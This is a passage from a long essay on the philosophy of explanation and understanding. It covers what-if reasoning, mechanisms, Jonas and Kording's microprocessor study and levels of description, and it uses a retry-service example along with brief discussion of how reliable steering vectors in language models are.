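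Steering vectors work less well on new inputs. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) tested them on 540 synthetic questions that covered nine target behaviours and were unlike the data used to build the vectors. The vectors had no obvious effect, except perhaps a faint one at moderate strengths. According to the literature review in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that even a minor rewording of a prompt could stop a vector from working. The review also describes a limit on vector strength. Panickssery and colleagues found that a strength of one, in either direction, lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge by only a couple of percentage points, but that large strengths damaged the quality of its writing.

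*Steering off Course* (2025) tested three popular steering methods on a range of models and tasks and called all of them extremely brittle. This result is partly about scope in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense. A method that fails on a second model may still be dependable on the first, so the tests with new questions and reworded prompts matter more to a developer who uses only one model.

A more direct approach is to measure how much of the effect remains after a particular change of conditions. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a score for this. Testers choose a steering strength, keep it fixed, and measure the overall effect on prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The overall effect includes both the intended change and any harm to the model's fluency and ability to follow instructions. Testers compare the steered model with the unsteered one in each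 language, because the unsteered model may already behave differently across languages. The score is the average effect in the four other languages divided by the effect in English. Like Thompson's ten chips, it tests a change chosen in advance, so a vector that keeps its effect across languages could still fail in a longer conversation.

Braun and colleagues also looked for warning signs that a developer could check before using a steering vector. Each pair of contrasting examples gives a difference in activations. Steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of example were clearly separate. A developer therefore has a reason to distrust the vector when the differences point in many directions. Agreement among them is weaker evidence for the vector than disagreement is against it, because it comes from the examples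 used to build the vector, and models that agree in every test can still behave differently in use.

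## Is being able to answer what-if questions the same as understanding?

An engineer who knows how one quantity depends on another, and the range over which that relationship holds, can answer many what-if questions correctly. Some philosophers think understanding is this ability. Others think a person could get every answer right and still not understand. The debate is largely about two imaginary people: a child who learns the cause of a fire from an expert, and an operator who has memorised a long table of correct what-if answers.

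### Understanding as performance

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, hold that understanding a phenomenon means being able to draw correct what-if inferences about it. Memorising true statements isn't enough, because a person must be able to use her knowledge. She understands more as she can draw more correct inferences and draw them more precisely, although some inferences matter more than others for theory or for practice.

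They argue mainly from how people judge one another's understanding. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands levers asks what would happen if the pivot moved. The pupil may need a mental model of a lever to answer, but the teacher judges that model by the answers. The same standard separates understanding from the feeling of understanding, which often misleads people.

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, describes three ways to show understanding. A mechanic shows it by controlling or repairing an engine. An astronomer, who cannot intervene on a star, can show it by predicting what the star will do. Scientists must also be able to explain, so a skill that nobody can put into words is not enough in science. Ylikoski writes that, in general, the ability can have any basis as long as the performance is correct. This makes it hard to deny that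 someone who has only memorised the answers understands.

### The boy and the fire chief

An older tradition treats understanding-why as knowledge. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that it requires more knowledge of causes, not a special kind of knowledge. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015) that knowing is necessary and sufficient for understanding. Kareem Khalifa's definition, which Verreault-Julien discusses in *Understanding With Models*, requires a person to know that the explaining fact is true, that the fact to be explained is true, and how the first explains the second.

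Duncan Pritchard offers a counterexample. A house burns down, and the owner's young son asks the fire chief why. The chief tells him that the wiring was faulty. The boy now seems to know why the house burned down, since he has a true answer from a reliable source. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard denies that the boy understands why the house burned down. To understand, the boy would also need a sound explanation of how the faulty wiring caused the fire.

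Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, replies that people can know a cause in two ways. In his arithmetic comparison, someone who trusts a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 knows a necessary truth without seeing that it has to be true. Likewise, the boy may accept the chief's sentence and repeat it to his friends, or he may grasp that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. For Grimm, grasping a dependence means seeing how a change in one thing would or would not change another. He counts this as knowledge of the dependence itself rather than of a sentence about it.

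On Grimm's view, a boy who grasps this much has some understanding, and the chief has more. Similarly, a cook whose eyes water knows that the onions are the cause, while a chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible also knows that an onion without them would be harmless. Grimm argues that if only the chemist understood, it would be hard to see why chemistry should be enough. We might have to require knowledge of basic physics, and then hardly anyone would understand anything.

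But the boy only needs to know what "because" means to turn "it burnt down because of X" into "without X it would not have burnt down". If the chief had blamed a faulty solenoid, the boy could have answered without knowing what a solenoid is. A more revealing question is whether the house would have burnt down if someone had switched off the electricity at the mains. The chief can say that it would not, because the wires needed a current to heat up, but the boy cannot work this out from what the chief told him.

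### Knowing a cause and being able to use it

Alison Hills holds that understanding-why involves a set of abilities that she calls cognitive control, and that a person can know a reason without having them. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, quotes her list. Applied to the retry service, it implies that an engineer who understands why users rarely see errors can, in the right circumstances:

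1. follow a colleague's explanation of it;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. infer from the retries that errors will be rare;
4. infer what would happen in a similar case, such as a retry limit of one;
5. name the retries as the reason when she hears that errors are rare;
6. name the right reason in a similar case, such as another service with even fewer errors.

Grimm discusses Hills's example of someone who learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. Even if this is true, the person may still have no answer when asked about fish or about animals reared in better conditions.

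The philosophers Emily Sullivan and Hu reply that knowing a cause already requires abilities like these. Hu imagines a child who says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but can't say what would have happened if she hadn't. Intuitively, she doesn't even know that her push moved the car. In Sullivan's example, 9-volt batteries in a cardboard box start a house fire. Sullivan argues that anyone who knows this could also conclude that AA batteries would not have started it.

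Morita answers that the child with the car lacks the concept of causation, which she needs before she can know any cause. In the fire case, by contrast, the homeowner's daughter can learn about the 9-volt batteries from a parent she rightly trusts and still have no idea whether AA batteries would have been safe. She gained her knowledge by using an ability she already had, telling whom to believe, whereas understanding would give her a new ability. Morita also describes a student who reads in a good textbook that ammonia is polar, meaning that its charge is unevenly spread, because its molecule is shaped like a pyramid. The student knows this, but when she learns that a water molecule is bent, she may be unable to infer that water is polar too.

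This distinction also fits Jonathan Kvanvig's puzzle about luck. A reader in a room full of falsified history books happens to pick up the only accurate one and learns from it that the Comanches dominated the southern plains because of their superior horsemanship. Her luck seems to prevent her from knowing this, but Kvanvig thinks she can still understand it. On Morita's account, we judge knowledge by how someone came to hold a belief, and understanding by what they can now do. An engineer who happens to open the one correct page of an unreliable manual may be in the same position as Kvanvig's reader.

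The boy may still lack information rather than ability. Lawler, in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, treats Pritchard's explanatory story as an answer to the question "What does that have to do with it?" and argues that people can learn at least some such answers from others. The chief could have given the boy the missing information by telling him that a current heats damaged wires and that the heat set the wall alight. But the boy could memorise this longer story without being able to use it, so answering the question about the mains is a better test of his understanding than repeating the story.

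### Dependence without explanation

Dellsén argues in *Beyond Explanation* that a person can understand a phenomenon without having an explanation of it. On his account, someone understands a phenomenon if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it does and does not depend on. His claim is not about understanding why a particular fact holds.

One of Dellsén's examples is an electron that goes left or right with equal probability. Nothing determines which way it goes, so there is no explanation of why it went left rather than right. Even so, a physicist whose model shows that the direction depends on nothing understands the system better than one who is still looking for a hidden cause. Khalifa has objected that a fact can explain a chance outcome if the probabilities would have been different without it. Dellsén therefore adds a second process with the same odds.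 Learning which process the electron went through doesn't change the probabilities, so by Khalifa's standard it explains nothing about the direction, but Dellsén thinks it still improves our understanding of what happened.

Another example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain fixed orbits. The model explained why hydrogen gives off light only at particular wavelengths, but it assumed the orbits without explaining them. Dellsén argues that physicists came to understand the atom better, even though they had explained only the light. Verreault-Julien makes a similar case for a model by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, who used it to prove that under certain conditions all markets can balance at once. The model does not explain any actual economy, but economists can use it to work out what follows if one of the conditions fails.

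These examples are a problem for the view that understanding requires an explanation, but not for Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, because "it would have made no difference" can also be a correct answer to a what-if question. Such answers are useful too, since an operator who knows that individual connection failures are random will not spend time looking for a setting that causes them.

Dellsén's account has a different weakness. He uses "grasp" as a placeholder for whatever relation a person must have to the model, and allows that a set of propositions in her mind might be enough to represent the model. The apprentice who only memorised the alarm clock's circuit diagram might then count as understanding the clock. To exclude him, Dellsén would have to say that grasping a model includes being able to use it.

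### The memorised table

Suppose an operator memorises how often users of the retry service see an error, for every retry limit from zero to three and every whole number of requests up to 1,100 a second. Somebody else calculated all 4,400 entries correctly. If a colleague asks about 800 requests a second with a limit of one, she answers "one in 10,000" at once. But she knows "retry limit" only as a column heading, and doesn't know that the service resends anything.

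Most of us would hesitate to say that she understands why errors are rare. By Ylikoski's standard, though, it is hard to deny that she does, since he allows the ability to answer what-if questions to have any basis. He and Kuorikoski could object that she is reciting answers rather than inferring them. But they also hold that the criteria for understanding are public, and nobody could tell whether she was reciting or inferring from her answers to these 4,400 questions.

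One response is that she has too many separate facts. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a form of compression, which the newsletter essay *Understanding understanding* contrasts with collecting separate facts. An engineer can recover the whole table from two short formulas and the server's capacity. The parable *Artificial Addition* describes a world in which nobody knows the short rule for addition, and pocket calculators give correct answers by looking them up in a giant table of sums that someone has typed in.

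Compression alone isn't enough for understanding, however. The shortened model of the retry service, E = 0.1F, was compact too, but it gave the wrong answer about switching retries off. A short rule also has to give correct what-if answers, not just reproduce past records. Even that may not be enough, because the operator could replace most of her table with the formula p^(r+1) and learn that by rote too.

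New cases are a better test. Hills's fourth ability would require the operator to handle a retry limit of five, but her table has no entry for it. Somebody could give her a bigger table, but covering every case soon becomes impossible. A system with 20 settings that each take ten values has 10²⁰ combinations, and reading them out at one a second would take about three trillion years. A being with unlimited memory might still pass every test without understanding anything. For people, though, correct answers to unfamiliar questions are good evidence that they are not relying on a table.

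The most revealing new cases change something that the table leaves out. All the operator's figures assume that attempts fail independently. Suppose instead that the network is down 1% of the time, for several minutes at a time, and that the service makes all four attempts within a few seconds. If one attempt fails, the others will almost always fail too, so about one request in 100 will fail for users whatever the retry limit. An engineer who knows that the formula holds only if attempts fail independently can work this out, but the operator can't get it from her table or from a formula she has learnt by rote.

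Another proposal is that understanding requires seeing how the answers connect. Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, adapts an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who writes a letter of recommendation for a job candidate. Without the letter, the candidate's grandchildren would never have existed. One account is that the letter won the candidate a job at Cornell, where the candidate met a partner and had children, who had children of their own. Another is that Lewis admired the candidate's dissertation, the letter went by post, and someone on the hiring committee admired Lewis. Siegel argues that both accounts let us answer the same number of what-if questions about the grandchildren, but only the first lets us understand why they exist. In Siegel's view, we must see how each event bears on the outcome, as we do when following a story.

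The example shows that counting answers to what-if questions is a poor measure of understanding. It doesn't show that understanding goes beyond such questions, because the two accounts answer different ones. We need the account that mentions the partner to work out whether the grandchildren would exist if the candidate had taken the job but met nobody at Cornell. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can say that this question matters more than one about the job.

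Seeing how the answers are related also helps people catch mistakes. If a misprint in the table gave one in 10,000 for a limit of two, an engineer would notice that it broke the pattern, but the operator would memorise it with the rest. Her table is useful within its range, and she may understand a little, in Grimm's sense, if she sees that errors depend on the limit. But because she doesn't see how the answers are related, there are questions she can't answer and mistakes she can't detect. The ability view can therefore account for her case, provided that we test people on questions whose answers they have not already learnt.

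### Answers from a simulator or an AI assistant

An operator who gets every what-if answer from a simulator is like the table-holder, except that the table is now outside her head. Scientists often reason with equations, diagrams and computer models, so Kuorikoski and Ylikoski treat these tools as extensions of thought and scientific understanding as a collective achievement. On that view, the operator and the simulator might together understand the retry service quite well, though she might not understand it without the simulator.

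How an operator uses a simulator affects what she learns from it. One operator types in a retry limit and copies down the result. Another tries limits of zero, one and two, notices that errors become a hundred times rarer with each added retry, and predicts one in 100 million for a limit of three before running it. Both get correct answers from the simulator, but only the second has begun to find the pattern for herself.

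An AI assistant can also give reasons, which makes it more like the fire chief than the table. If Lawler is right about testimony, an operator can learn an explanatory story from the assistant, provided that the story is true. She shows that she has understood the story by putting it in her own words and answering the next question before the assistant does. If she can only pass on the assistant's answers, she is like Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program. Big Questions Online's *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?* argues that Watson gave answers without grasping what made them correct, and that people know some facts in the same way. Whether such answers are enough for changing a system safely is a separate question.

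In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, Stuart also distinguishes skills from mere abilities. Finding tumours in X-rays is a skill because a person has to learn it and can control how she uses it, whereas good eyesight is only an ability. For Stuart, practical understanding requires skills that a person deserves credit for developing. A scientist can therefore increase her practical understanding by using AI, as a tool or a collaborator, to improve her own skills. Stuart denies that any current or near-future algorithm has this kind of understanding.

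### Learning from opaque models

Trained models are often opaque, meaning their inner workings are too complex for people to follow. Stuart describes the worry, discussed by Florian Boge and others, that we therefore can't be sure their outputs are justified. Yet scientists seem to gain new understanding from these models. Sullivan, who also devised the battery example, explains this by comparing them to toy models, which scientists deliberately make much simpler than the world.

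The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a toy model of this kind. Imaginary residents move around a grid whenever too few of their neighbours are like them, and separate neighbourhoods form even if each resident would accept a mixed one. Anyone can see how the model works, but whether it explains segregation in a real city depends on whether people there move for similar reasons, which nobody can learn from the grid. This suggests that evidence linking a model to the world can matter more than being able to see inside it.

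The retry service partly supports this. Its ordinary-day formula is completely transparent but gives wrong answers above capacity. An opaque model trained on experiments at many loads might do better. But if it were trained only on the logs, its answers could easily reflect the association between retries and outages rather than the effect of retries. An engineer needs evidence about interventions to rely on either model's what-if answers, and transparency does not provide it.

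Opacity is still a drawback, because tests cover only the conditions that somebody has tried. An engineer with a transparent model can find the assumption that attempts fail independently and ask whether it will hold on a less reliable network. With an opaque model, she may not know that it depends on such an assumption. Then, whenever conditions change, she is in the same position as the table-holder and cannot tell which of the model's answers still apply, however well it did in tests.

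## Does an explanation have to describe the mechanism?

An engineer who can't see inside a model may not know which of its answers still apply when conditions change. The obvious remedy is to look inside. Some philosophers go further and think that explaining a system's behaviour requires describing the parts that produce it.

### Parts and activities

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In the retry service, the entities include the loop, the timer and the queue, and the activities include resending, timing and holding requests. These are organised so that the timer has to run out before the loop resends anything. A complete description leaves no gap between stages. An engineer who knows that requests time out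 and that the load then rises, but not what happens in between, has only what Machamer and colleagues call a sketch.

Every description of a mechanism stops at some level of detail. Molecular biologists stop at activities such as chemical bonding, which they no longer find puzzling, and programmers usually stop at function calls. Machamer and colleagues accept that the stopping point differs between fields and changes over time, and they don't claim that every explanation describes a mechanism. But they think activities explain in a way that regularities cannot, writing that it is "not the regularities that explain but the activities that sustain the regularities".

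One of their own examples shows a risk in this view. In 1954 the biologist James Watson proposed that RNA had holes of different shapes, and that each amino acid fell into the hole that fitted it, which put the amino acids in the right order to form a protein. This mechanism is easy to picture, but it is false. Species with very different DNA turned out to have very similar RNA in their ribosomes, where cells assemble proteins, so holes in that RNA could not explain why their proteins differed so much. Machamer and colleagues say that a mistaken mechanism can still make a phenomenon intelligible. If so, an engineer can find a mistaken mechanism intelligible and repair the wrong part as a result.

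### Telling parts from bystanders

A description of a mechanism should leave out anything that accompanies the system's behavior without contributing to it. In 2007, Craver proposed a test for this called mutual manipulability. Something is a working part of a system if changing it changes what the whole system does, and changing what the whole system does also changes it. His example of something that fails this test is the blood flow that brain scanners measure. It rises when someone works on a mental task, but preventing the rise would not stop the person from doing the task.

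*Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) describes a problem with the test. Craver required the changes to be interventions in Woodward's sense, so a change to the whole had to affect the part only through the whole. But what the whole system does consists of what its parts do, so anything that changes the whole also changes some of the parts directly. The intervention Craver required is therefore impossible.

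Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, answered the critics with a new test, which treats the system's behaviour as a link between an input and an output. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the timer is part of what makes the load climb when the database slows down. She would run three experiments:

1. Slow the database and stop the timer. The load should no longer climb as it did.
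2. Leave the database alone and make the timer run out early. The load should climb anyway.
3. Slow the database and only watch. The timer should run out.

The timer must also behave much the same way in all three experiments. If it ran out a thousand times a second in the second experiment and twice a second in the third, the results would not show that the timer matters in normal use.

Baumgartner and Casini object that these experiments only find ordinary causes between the input and the output, whereas Craver had set out to describe a non-causal relation between a whole and its parts. They add that the new test can't show that something is *not* a part. Craver and colleagues themselves give the example of a person with two kidneys, where removing one has no visible effect because the other can do the job alone.

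The first objection should not worry an engineer, because she can use the same experiments to find parts and causes. The second matters in practice because a component whose removal changes nothing may be useless or may be a backup that she will need later.

### Mechanisms as sets of dependences

Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, agreed that explanation and the discovery of mechanisms are closely connected, but argued that a description of a mechanism is itself a set of claims about counterfactual dependence. He set four conditions for an acceptable model of a mechanism. The model must describe an organised set of parts, and it must describe each part's behaviour with a generalisation that is invariant under interventions. Each generalisation must also be changeable, in principle, without changing the others, which is the modularity introduced earlier. Finally, the model must show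 how the overall result would vary if somebody changed the parts or their inputs.

His simplest example is a block sliding down a slope at an angle θ. Gravity pulls it down the slope and friction resists, so its acceleration is

a = g sin θ − μg cos θ

where g is the strength of gravity and μ measures how rough the surfaces are. On a 30° slope with μ = 0.3, the block accelerates at about 2.4 metres per second squared. Greasing the slope so that μ falls to 0.1 raises this to about 4.1 and leaves the gravitational part of the formula alone. Moving the original slope to the moon reduces the acceleration to about 0.4, but the rule relating friction to the force between the surfaces still holds. Because each part can change separately, someone who knows both rules can work out the result of a change that nobody has tried.

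Woodward also gives an example that challenges the view that activities do all the explaining. The bacterium *E. coli* makes enzymes that digest lactose, but only when lactose is present. Otherwise a protein called the repressor binds to the DNA and blocks the genes for the enzymes. When lactose arrives, the cell turns some of it into allolactose, which disables the repressor, and the genes switch on. So allolactose causes the cell to make the enzymes by removing what prevented it from making them. As with the gardener's unwatered plant, no energy obviously passes from the cause to the effect. Biologists can name an activity for each step, such as binding, but Woodward argues that a list of activities does not explain why the whole sequence counts as productive. Counterfactual dependence explains this, since the cell would not make the enzymes without allolactose.

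Experiments on the bacterium can also decide between two proposed mechanisms. Mutants that can't make the repressor produce the enzymes at full rate whether or not lactose is present. If lactose switched the genes on directly, we would not expect these mutants to produce the enzymes at full rate without it. For Woodward, saying that the repressor model is correct largely means that it predicts results like this one.

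A mechanist can accept all of this and still say that Woodward has described how we test for a mechanism rather than what a mechanism is. That dispute makes little difference to someone repairing the retry service, because both sides would give her the same account of the loop, the timer and the queue. Two other disagreements do affect her, one over whether a correct rule about inputs and outputs explains anything by itself, and one over whether more detail makes an explanation better.

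### Rules without parts

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism. The retry formula p^(r+1) meets this condition because r corresponds to the loop's retry limit, p to how often the connection fails, and the exponent to the attempts that the service makes one after another.

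Suppose an operator has experimented with the setting and found that each extra retry makes visible errors a hundred times rarer, but she doesn't know what the setting does inside the program. Her rule is correct and would meet Woodward's minimum requirement for an explanation. Kaplan and Craver would say it only describes what needs explaining.

Mechanists can point to a famous case. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that accurately predict the course of a nerve impulse, but they insisted that the equations did not explain it. Mechanists hold that an explanation emerged gradually, as later researchers discovered the details of the underlying mechanism.

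This dispute is partly about the word "explain". From her rule, the operator knows that errors are rare today because the limit is three and not zero, and she knows what to do if she wants fewer. But she has no way to foresee when the rule will fail. An engineer who knows that the setting controls resending can foresee, for instance, that the rule fails in a long network outage. So even someone who cares only about what-if questions has a reason to want the mechanism, because knowing the parts lets her answer more of them.

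### When detail helps

According to Ross's *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, Kaplan and Craver hold that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic, and that a model explains better as it includes more relevant detail. Baumgartner and Casini quote Craver as wanting a good mechanistic explanation to describe "all and only" the components relevant to the phenomenon. On this view, adding the colour of the server's case would not improve the account of the retry service.

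Critics think that even accurate detail about working parts can make an explanation worse. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld borrow an example from the psychologist William James. Iron filings move towards a magnet, and Romeo moves towards Juliet. If a wall is in the way, the filings press against it, but Romeo climbs over. "He went that way to reach Juliet" holds whichever route he takes, whereas a description of his muscle movements fits only one route. They argue that explanations by function gain value from not depending on any particular mechanism. Chirimuuta (2014) likewise argues in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* that some explanations in computational neuroscience are hard to reconcile with the demand that models correspond to mechanisms.

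Machamer and colleagues demanded less detail than this debate might suggest. They wrote that nobody can properly understand a channel in a nerve cell's membrane without knowing its role in the nerve impulse, so the higher levels of a mechanism matter as much as the lower ones.

Whether a detail helps an explanation seems to depend on the question. On an ordinary day, the exact length of the retry service's timer barely affects how many users see errors, so including it only makes the explanation longer. But when the database slows down, the timer's length determines how many slow replies the service counts as failures, and an explanation that omits it is wrong. An engineer should therefore include a detail when it would change an answer she needs.

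### Disabling a chip one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience would reveal how a simple computer chip works. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles. Engineers understand it completely, so Jonas and Kording could check their results. Other researchers had already photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected and written a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it.

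Their main experiment copied studies of brain damage. They forced each transistor, one at a time, to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game.

| Games that failed when the transistor was stuck on | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The chip's transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and any program can use them. No transistor belongs to one game, but the results made some seem to, and a careless researcher might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording thought the pattern was unlikely to carry over to other games.

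Their other methods only observed the chip. Some transistors switched more often when the last dot on the screen had a certain brightness, although the ones they examined had no direct connection with brightness. A statistical method for detecting influence from past activity got some connections right, but for Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the chip's other registers. Another method picked out signals that matched the chip's clock. None of these methods revealed anything close to what an electrical engineering student learns about how a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

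### Too little or the wrong kind?

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* concludes that interventions on the processor could not explain how it worked. There is a good argument for this. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor under each game, which gave them 10,530 correct answers to what-if questions. Someone who memorised them all would be like the operator with her table. She would know exactly which faults stop Space Invaders from starting, but not that the chip can add. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* similarly imagines a researcher who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She learns that the display needs the video card and the files need the disk, but she may still not understand how a computer works.

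However, the study does not clearly favour mechanists. Jonas and Kording also had a complete list of the chip's parts and connections, and this didn't give them an understanding of the chip either. A mechanist can reply that a wiring diagram leaves out what groups of transistors do together. That is true, but the missing description would then be less detailed than the wiring diagram, because it would describe adders and registers instead of single transistors.

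The experiment also used a poor set of interventions. It changed one transistor at a time, always in the same way, while the chip started a game, and recorded only whether the first picture appeared. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the results would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

A one-bit adder shows how much better a different experiment could do. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1, which are a digit from each of two numbers and a carry from the previous column. An experimenter can learn what the circuit does by trying all eight combinations of inputs. The first output is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and the second is 1 when at least two are. Eight such circuits in a row add two eight-digit binary numbers. The row has 17 inputs, so testing every combination would take 131,072 trials. Testing each circuit separately takes 64 trials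 in total, and if the circuits are modular, the experimenter can work out what the whole row does from how they connect.

But she can do this only if she already knows which transistors make up an adder and which wires are its inputs. Without that knowledge, even disabling the transistors in pairs would take more than six million trials per game. *Stanford's Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that testing the chip module by module might eventually produce the description an engineer wants, but that nobody knows what the brain's modules are.

 

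The chip results therefore show mainly that these were the wrong interventions. But the mechanists have a point, because an experimenter needs some idea of the parts before she can choose good interventions. The interventions can then show whether that idea was right. According to Woodward, if changing one supposed part always alters how another behaves, that is a sign that the division into parts is wrong. He notes that psychologists often draw the mind as connected boxes with little evidence that anyone could change one box separately, which he considers a reason to doubt the diagrams.

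### Finding a part and knowing what to change

Knowing where something happens in a system does not always tell an engineer where to change it. To give Donkey Kong an extra life, a programmer would edit the game's program, which is not among the chip's 3,510 transistors, rather than the "Donkey Kong transistors". Similarly, on the afternoon when the database slowed down, requests piled up in the queue, but lowering the retry limit would have reduced the load, while lengthening the queue would not.

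Developers of trained models face the same difficulty. Just as some transistors followed the brightness of the screen, part of a neural network may become active whenever the text contains flattery, yet have no control over whether the model flatters. Even an internal difference that developers can use to steer the model is an unreliable guide, since the steering vectors that Braun and colleagues tested often had the opposite of the intended effect. Internal measurements can still help with a more modest task, such as identifying bad vectors in advance, as they did in the same study.

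To find out whether an internal description improves control, a developer has to compare it with the simplest alternative. To make a model flatter less, for example, the simplest method is to ask it to in the prompt. If a steering vector reduces flattery compared with doing nothing, that shows only that the vector has an effect. The description has improved control only if steering works better than a good instruction on the same new inputs, with no more damage to the model's other answers.

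## At what level should a system be described?

An engineer can describe the same processor as 3,510 transistors or as a set of adders and registers. These descriptions differ in level, meaning how coarse or fine their variables are. Coarse variables are easier to work with, but if they are badly chosen, some what-if questions about them have no answer.

### A change with no single effect

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who find that high cholesterol leads to heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, and that LDL causes heart disease while HDL prevents it. With invented figures, the risks are:

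| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In this imaginary population, the average risk is about 0.48. A treatment that sets total cholesterol to medium could lower a patient's risk to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on which kind of cholesterol it changes. So the question "What would happen if this patient's total were medium?" has no single answer. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

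A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If the trial drug raised HDL and lowered LDL, the treated patients would have a risk of 0.1, and the results would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could give a risk of 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines think it would be honest to report both figures, to weight them by how likely each kind of change is, or to say that nobody can tell.

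They then change the figures so that both ways of reaching a medium total give a risk of 0.3. Setting the total now has a definite effect on heart disease, but it still has no definite effect on a second disease that depends on HDL alone. Whether a variable is too coarse therefore depends on the outcome in question.

The load on the retry service's database can be ambiguous in the same way. Until now, every request has counted the same. Suppose instead that each second brings 700 lookups, which take one unit of work each, and 100 searches, which take 20 each. That makes 2,700 units, and the database can do only 2,500. If the load fell from 800 requests a second to 750, whether the database could keep up would depend on which requests were removed. Removing 50 lookups would leave 2,650 units, which is still too many, while removing 50 searches would leave 1,700.

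An engineer who measures load in units of work avoids this ambiguity, because the database keeps up below 2,500 units whatever the mix of requests. But she can't tell from the units alone how many customers she has to turn away, because she could cut the load by 200 units by refusing either 200 lookups or 10 searches.

### How much detail to keep

Variables can also be too fine. Suppose that all 100 searches were for blue bicycles, and the incident report lists "searches for blue bicycles" as the cause of the overload. That is true in a sense, since the database would have coped if those customers had looked up their orders instead. But searches for kettles would have overloaded it just as badly, so blocking the phrase "blue bicycle" would not prevent other searches from overloading it.

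The philosopher Stephen Yablo's standard example is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. "It pecked because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "because the target was scarlet". Yablo's idea, which he called *proportionality*, is that a cause should contain just enough detail for its effect.

In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) argues that the scarlet explanation is true but incomplete. The pigeon would not have pecked at a blue target, so the colour did make a difference, but the explanation leaves out that the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. On his revised version of proportionality, we should prefer, other things being equal, the explanation that more fully shows what the outcome depends on. A chart listing every shade and whether the pigeon pecks at it would do this as well as the word "red" does, so proportionality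 allows the coarser variable but doesn't require it.

Woodward uses *conditional irrelevance* to test when we can safely drop finer detail. Suppose a coarse variable and some finer ones all affect an outcome. The finer ones are conditionally irrelevant if changing them makes no difference to the outcome while the coarse variable is held fixed. The positions and speeds of individual molecules in a gas come close to passing this test, because they hardly affect the gas's large-scale behaviour once we fix its temperature and the few other thermodynamic variables.

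If the question is whether the database keeps up, units of work pass the test but requests per second do not. A description of Thompson's evolved circuit that gives only its configuration also fails, because the circuit's output depended on temperature too. Some systems may have no coarse variables that pass. Woodward acknowledges that detail is seldom completely irrelevant, and that for some systems nobody may be able to find a usable high-level description.

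### Are high-level explanations ever better?

Scientists usually explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes, not by the position of every fox. Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that the interventionist account can't show why the first explanation is better. Interventionists let almost anything with two possible values count as a variable, and she thinks this is too permissive.

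Her main target is an earlier version of Woodward's proportionality, which required each value of the cause to go with a different value of the effect. A variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan" meets this requirement as well as "red or not red" does, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. An interventionist could exclude it by requiring the cause to cover all the ways the outcome might come about. But the pigeon might also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain. Under the new requirement, the best explanation would then be that it saw red *or* got food *or* was tickled *or* had its brain stimulated, which explains very little about why it pecked.

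Adding a preference for stability under background changes does not solve this, because someone can always write the conditions into the variable, as in "saw red in good light, or got food in fresh air, or …", and make it perfectly stable. Franklin-Hall also points out that an explanation that describes the mechanism lets us answer every what-if question that the coarser one does, and more. Judging explanations by how many of these questions they let us answer would therefore always favor more detail.

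Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that changing the colour alone would have stopped the pigeon pecking, because nobody had fed or tickled it. The explanation that cites red includes this fact, but the long "or" explanation tells us only that the pigeon would not have pecked if all the possible causes had been absent. Woodward replies that the "or" explanation merges variables that can change separately. A blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling, and a single merged variable cannot represent that difference.

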